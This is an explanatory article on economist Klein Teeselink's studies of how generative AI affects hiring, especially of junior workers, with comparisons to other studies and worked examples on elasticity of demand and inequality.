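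The economy was also slowing. Egan warns that the most exposed occupations may be more sensitive to the business cycle, and concludes that AI is probably amplifying a slowdown in youth employment rather than causing it alone. His figures start in mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, so they may include a decline that had already begun.

In the American data, the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and it remained when the researchers excluded technology firms. They also found that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was not just the end of a hiring boom. Klein Teeselink's data begin in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, so they cannot be used for the same check.

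Some shocks would instead hide part of AI's effect. Serôdio notes that higher minimum wages for young people and new employment rules have made young workers more expensive to hire. These changes probably hurt shops and restaurants most, which have low exposure to AI. By reducing employment in the comparison group, they would make the losses in exposed firms look smaller.

Serôdio also points out that employment among 16- to 24-year-olds fell most in transport, retail, hospitality and communications, which he ranks among the least exposed sectors. This is strong evidence that AI did not cause most of Britain's youth employment problem, though it could still have had a smaller effect in well-paid offices. Klein Teeselink's findings are harder to reconcile with Serôdio's claim that total employment has grown faster in highly exposed occupations than in others. LinkedIn profiles and official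 statistics cover different workers, which may explain some of the conflict. Until somebody resolves it, it would be unwise to apply Klein Teeselink's estimates to the whole British workforce.

### Uncertainty and the training of juniors

By May 2026, Klein Teeselink was cautious about his findings. He told Singh that the results, taken at face value, might suggest that AI was replacing workers, but they "could all just reflect uncertainty". Firms may be hiring less because they don't know whether they will need the same people in a few years, even if AI does little of the work today. He did not think the study decisively showed either automation, in which AI replaces workers, or augmentation, in which it makes them more useful.

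This explanation fits the concentration of the effects among juniors. A firm may need several years to recover the cost of training a graduate, whereas an experienced employee is useful immediately, so doubts about the future make hiring graduates less attractive. The explanation could also account for why hiring fell in exposed firms even though few managers said that AI had reduced their workforce.

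Klein Teeselink's later work with Daniel Carey gives the idea some support. They found that job postings fell more in countries with stricter employment protection, which King's College London attributed to firms' reluctance to hire people they might struggle to dismiss. But the pattern would also fit real replacement by AI, because where dismissals are difficult, a firm that needs fewer people has to shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled. A better test would follow hiring as firms learn what AI can do for them. If uncertainty is the cause, firms that find they still need junior staff should start recruiting them again.

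Whatever the cause, Klein Teeselink worries about how the next generation will gain expertise. Juniors traditionally accept low pay and tedious work in exchange for learning the job well enough to become experts. If AI does the tedious work, employers lose their immediate reason to hire juniors. Yet using AI well usually requires expertise, for example to recognise when its answer is wrong. He called this one of the main policy problems and said nobody yet had a clear solution.

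Individual firms may have little incentive to solve it, because competitors can hire away the people they train. The Star's *Landing a first job is getting pricier in UK* (2026), which cites the King's study, reports that some hedge funds now need one person overseeing an AI model where they once hired three junior analysts. It also includes the optimists' view that juniors freed from routine tasks can do more interesting and valuable work. That would help only if firms still hire juniors and those juniors can learn the basics without doing the routine tasks.

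The study gave politicians and universities some of the first British figures on generative AI's effect on jobs. King's College London cites its research on early job losses in *AI and Workforce Futures*, a programme that brings together researchers, employers and policymakers. Shortly before Vickers wrote about the study, the employment minister, Diana Johnson, said that her department had made no current assessment of AI's potential impact on employment. However, a Whitehall source told Vickers that officials had commissioned several pieces of research for internal use.

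## Later AI studies and his views on the future of work

The exposure scores in the UK study measure how many of a job's tasks AI could speed up, but not which ones. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey addressed that question in *AI, Automation, and Expertise*, a working paper circulated in January 2026. In September, Klein Teeselink published a paper on companies that had adopted AI with Bharat Chandar of Stanford University, one of the three economists who wrote the American "Canaries" study.

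### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Klein Teeselink and Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release. Postings fell by 6.1% on average in highly exposed occupations, such as basic administration and data entry, according to King's College London. But occupations with the same exposure fared differently depending on which of their tasks AI could do.

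If AI can do the hard parts of a job, more people can do what is left, and employers no longer have to pay extra for scarce expertise. The researchers give junior software engineers as an example. If AI does the easy parts, the remaining work is more specialised, so fewer people qualify and wages rise. Their example is a human resources specialist who no longer does paperwork and spends the day on difficult employee relations.

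The argument about easy tasks needs another step, because the specialist already had to be able to handle difficult disputes before AI. Suppose a department has six people who settle disputes and four who mostly file forms, all with the same job title. Once AI files the forms, the employer advertises only for people who can settle disputes. Fewer applicants qualify, which pushes pay up. The average advertised salary would also rise because the four lower-paid jobs are gone.

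*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's launch predicted "slightly higher wages" over the next two and a half years in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks. Klein Teeselink told Singh that these jobs were compared with jobs that had the same number of exposed tasks, but where AI could do the hard ones. He called the evidence early.

The employment results fit the theory less well. *Helping People Choose Careers* also describes earlier research by Autor and Thompson, who found that automating expert tasks lowers wages but opens the occupation to more workers. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), Klein Teeselink and Carey found that this kind of automation predicted both stagnant wages and job losses. One possible reason is that employers can stop advertising jobs within weeks, while people may take years to move into an occupation that has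 become easier.

*AI Exposure Scores* describes the differences it finds between countries as only suggestive. Besides the link with employment protection, job postings seemed to fall less where digital infrastructure was good. But 39 countries are few for such a comparison, and they differ in many other ways.

Klein Teeselink suggests retraining workers whose hard tasks AI may take over, with a focus on judgement, creativity and dealing with people. Where AI takes over the easy tasks, he suggests encouraging its adoption. The retraining advice is riskier because it depends on guessing which skills will still be hard to automate when the trainees finish.

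### Companies that adopted AI

In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They inferred that a company had adopted generative AI if it advertised jobs that involve using it, such as a job for a copywriter who can draft with ChatGPT.

This gives them a measure for many countries over several years, which surveys rarely provide. However, it misses companies whose staff use chatbots if their job advertisements don't mention it. More seriously, the method may overlook the adopters that cut back most, because a company that stops hiring after adopting AI publishes no advertisements.

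Growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI, so Chandar and Klein Teeselink compared the foreign affiliates of adopting companies with similar affiliates of other companies. For example, a German manufacturer might adopt AI because business in Germany is good, and its Brazilian subsidiary may get the same tools even if business in Brazil is ordinary. The parent's decision can then serve as an instrument for AI use abroad. The weak point is that a thriving parent may also send its subsidiaries money, customers and new managers, which could all change whom they hire.

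At companies that adopted AI, senior employment rose by 6.7%, junior employment fell by 3%, and the junior share of staff fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). The data cover January 2021 to March 2026.

The 3% fall in junior employment is the least certain of these figures. In their abstract, Chandar and Klein Teeselink attribute the lower junior share mainly to growth in senior employment, not to a fall in junior employment. For example, in a hypothetical company with 30 juniors and 70 seniors, the reported changes would leave about 29 juniors and 75 seniors, lowering the junior share from 30% to 28%. If the company had kept all 30 juniors, the share would still have fallen to 28.7%. About two-thirds of the change therefore comes from the increase in seniors, and the workforce would have become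 more senior even if the true change in junior numbers were zero.

The same company would grow by almost 4% overall, but the authors describe this growth as modest and their evidence for it as "suggestive". King's headline about the study links AI adoption to higher employment worldwide, a more confident claim than the authors make.

To interpret the results, the two economists split the change in demand for each group of workers into two parts:

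change in demand = firm-wide productivity effect + change in the group's tasks

A company that becomes more productive through AI can sell more and may need more staff of every kind. AI also takes over some tasks and creates others, which affects juniors and seniors differently. If the productivity effect raised demand for all staff by 2%, for example, the reported figures would imply that changes in tasks reduced demand for juniors by 5% and raised it for seniors by 4.7%. The paper's evidence for productivity gains is again only suggestive. Business Standard quotes the authors describing AI as "labor saving for junior workers and labor expanding for seniors" in exposed occupations, which is firmer than the wording of their abstract.

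### Whether this conflicts with the UK study

Klein Teeselink's UK study found that employment fell at highly exposed firms relative to other firms. Growth at companies that adopt AI doesn't necessarily contradict this, because many exposed firms don't adopt it. For example, suppose there are two accounting firms with 100 staff each. One adopts AI, wins clients from the other and grows to 104, while its rival shrinks to 88. A study of adoption would find growth, but a study of exposure would find that accounting firms lost 4% of their staff.

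Both kinds of study may also be biased, in opposite directions. Raymond and Dillon (2026) tested this in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, using a natural experiment with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that were already customers of GitHub, a platform for storing and managing code, and whose contract reviews were scheduled before Copilot existed. Buying a new tool during a review is easier than arranging a separate purchase, so firms with early reviews tended to adopt Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

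Among firms that adopted because of a review, Copilot reduced quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29% after a year, from about 55 people to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Departures did not rise, and the total number of technical staff stayed about the same.

Raymond and Dillon also found that adopters had been hiring faster than other firms before Copilot's launch, which would make adoption look better for employment than it is. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's use of foreign affiliates gives them some protection against this problem. Raymond and Dillon also estimate that general downturns in particular occupations explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. A study based on exposure could attribute that part of the fall to AI, and the UK study has little protection against this error.

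The Danish central bank's results are harder to reconcile with growth at firms that adopt AI. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) combined an official survey of firms' AI use with monthly records of every wage payment in Denmark. They projected each firm's employment from its growth in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far actual employment departed from that projection. By late 2025, firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below their projections than non-adopters had.

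Only adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff fell behind, by about 15%. They hired fewer people but did not increase layoffs. Larger adopters continued on their earlier trend. This may explain part of the difference from the 41-country study, since foreign affiliates belong to multinationals. When AI saves staff time, a small firm can perhaps do without its next recruit, while a multinational has more ways to use that time.

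Bonin and her colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Two years is a short period for projecting growth, especially for small firms and just after a pandemic. If the adopters had been growing unusually fast, some would have slowed down even without AI.

| Study | Comparison | Total employment | Juniors and exposed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein Teeselink's UK study | More and less exposed firms | −4.5% | Junior employment −5.8% |
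| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Foreign affiliates of adopters and similar affiliates | Modest growth (suggestive) | Junior share −1.9 points |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish adopters and non-adopters, each against its earlier path | −11% | Exposed occupations 25% below path |
| Raymond and Dillon | Firms with earlier and later contract reviews | No change in technical staff | Junior software engineering hires down about 40% |

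The studies agree more on who loses than on whether firms grow or shrink. In Germany too, employment of people starting their careers is falling in exposed occupations while total employment is stable, according to the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026). However, *New Evidence Contradicts Myth That AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes a study in which firms that used AI intensively grew in almost every type of job, including by 7.3% in engineering, and did not disproportionately replace juniors. But intensive users may be even more likely than other adopters to have been growing already.

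Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the extra job losses in Denmark's exposed industries to AI adopters. The rest arose because those industries had more shrinking firms of every kind. If Britain is similar, most of the gap the UK study found between exposed and other firms has little to do with the firms' own use of AI.

### Reinforcement learning and degree choices

Klein Teeselink has also tried to predict which jobs AI could learn next through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses AI models to rate 17,951 tasks in American occupations on how well they suit this training. Tasks that need a human body score zero. The models rate the others on eight qualities, such as whether anyone can check the result reliably and whether software can simulate the setting.

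Data entry keyers score highest, at 76 out of 100. Power plant operators and railroad conductors also score high, though they score low on older measures of exposure because their jobs involve little text. Mid-level staff are more exposed than beginners or executives, so the next jobs at risk may not be the junior ones. The authors caution that the index does not predict employment. A railway may keep its conductors because the law requires them, or because they cost less than building the training system.

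Applications to British degree courses in subjects heavily exposed to AI have so far increased, according to King's College London's summary of another of his studies. Applying could be reasonable for students who want senior careers in those fields, but they will start by looking for the junior jobs that employers seem to be cutting.

### Elasticity of demand

In his May 2026 interview with Singh, Klein Teeselink said that one of the most important questions about the future of work is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. He imagined a freelance researcher who sells ten reports a year at $10,000 each. AI halves the time each report takes, and competition then halves the price.

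What happens to the researcher depends on how many more reports people buy. If each report used to take five weeks, it now takes two and a half:

| Reports sold at $5,000 | Income | Weeks of work | Change in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50,000 | 25 | −50% |
| 15 | $75,000 | 37.5 | −25% |
| 20 | $100,000 | 50 | 0 |
| 25 | $125,000 | 62.5 | +25% |

If customers buy 25 reports, there is more work than one person can do in a year, so someone else is hired. If they buy 15, a quarter of the work disappears, even though they are buying 50% more research than before.

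If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε. Each report needs half the labour, so:

new labour ÷ old labour = 2^ε × ½ = 2^(ε − 1)

Labour grows if the elasticity, ε, is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Sales of 25 reports correspond to an elasticity of about 1.3, and sales of 15 to about 0.6.

The researcher earns $2,000 per week of work in every row of the table, because price and time fall by the same proportion. Klein Teeselink's work with Carey suggests that they often will not. If AI does the hard half of the research, more people can compete to do the rest and the price may fall below $5,000, whereas experts may be able to charge more if AI does the easy half.

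His historical example is the car industry, where assembly lines cut the labour needed per car but made cars cheap enough for ordinary families, and employment grew. In farming, machines also made food cheaper, but people can eat only so much, and most farm jobs disappeared. Klein Teeselink said that economists know little about which occupations would grow as car manufacturing did. He suggested looking at what rich people buy now, and said that if interior design cost 80% less, he would hire a designer every time he moved.

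The size of the saving also matters. If AI cut the time and price of a report by 90%, customers would have to buy ten times as many reports to keep the same number of researchers at work. If AI could do the whole job, more sales would create no work for researchers.

### How he uses AI himself

Klein Teeselink told Singh that he works with AI for about 80% of the day. He no longer writes code. He tells an AI coding tool, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, what he needs and checks the result. He also said he may no longer need a research assistant to write code. Research assistants are usually at the start of their careers, so this is a small example of the pattern in his own data.

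He expects this division of labour to spread. People who can find weaknesses in code should be in demand because far more people will be producing it, but those who only write code are at risk. Translators may spend less time translating and more time judging, for example, whether an advertisement would offend Hungarians.

This optimism about checking may not last. Reinforcement learning works best when results are easy to verify, and computing and mathematical occupations have the highest average score in his index. AI may therefore learn to check code nearly as well as it writes it. Training AI to judge what code to write, or what will offend Hungarians, looks harder because these questions often have no agreed right answer.

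### Inequality and the long run

Asked about inequality, Klein Teeselink said he was "very worried". If AI does more of the work, more of the income may go to the owners of capital, who are already richer than average. The high achievers who adopt AI first may also pull further ahead. He sees this in academia, where he thinks the people who have used AI to speed up their research substantially are mostly a few at top British and American universities. The best tools can also cost £200 a month, which many people cannot afford.

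These worries are compatible with his suggestion in the UK paper that language models might reduce wage inequality. Pay gaps between occupations could narrow while the gap between the best software engineers and their colleagues widens and shareholders gain more than anyone.

He also sees one way AI could reduce inequality. A child in a remote village with an unreliable teacher could take a personal course in algebra or a foreign language on a phone, something until now available mostly to families who could pay for tutors. That benefit would take years to show up in wages, though, and the child would still need a job market that rewards what they had learned.

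Klein Teeselink told Singh that he is not a macroeconomist, but expects AI to transform the labour market completely and the transition to be painful. He mentioned possible social upheaval and a gradual disempowerment in which people feel increasingly distant from society. He gave taxi drivers as an example of people who might suffer. Ten years ago he doubted that self-driving cars would succeed, but he now expects that within ten years it will be unethical to let humans drive.

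He is more hopeful about the longer run. Even if AI could do all productive work better than humans, he thinks people might still pay for things because a human does them. He said nobody would go to see a robot dance, even if it danced better than a professional ballet dancer. He imagines he might run reading groups in which he interprets AI's explanations of economic models, and says he would be delighted to.

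People already pay for live music even though recordings are cheaper, so the idea is plausible. But if most income goes to the owners of AI, as he fears, and governments don't redistribute some of it, the dancers and reading-group leaders would depend on what a small number of rich people want to pay for.
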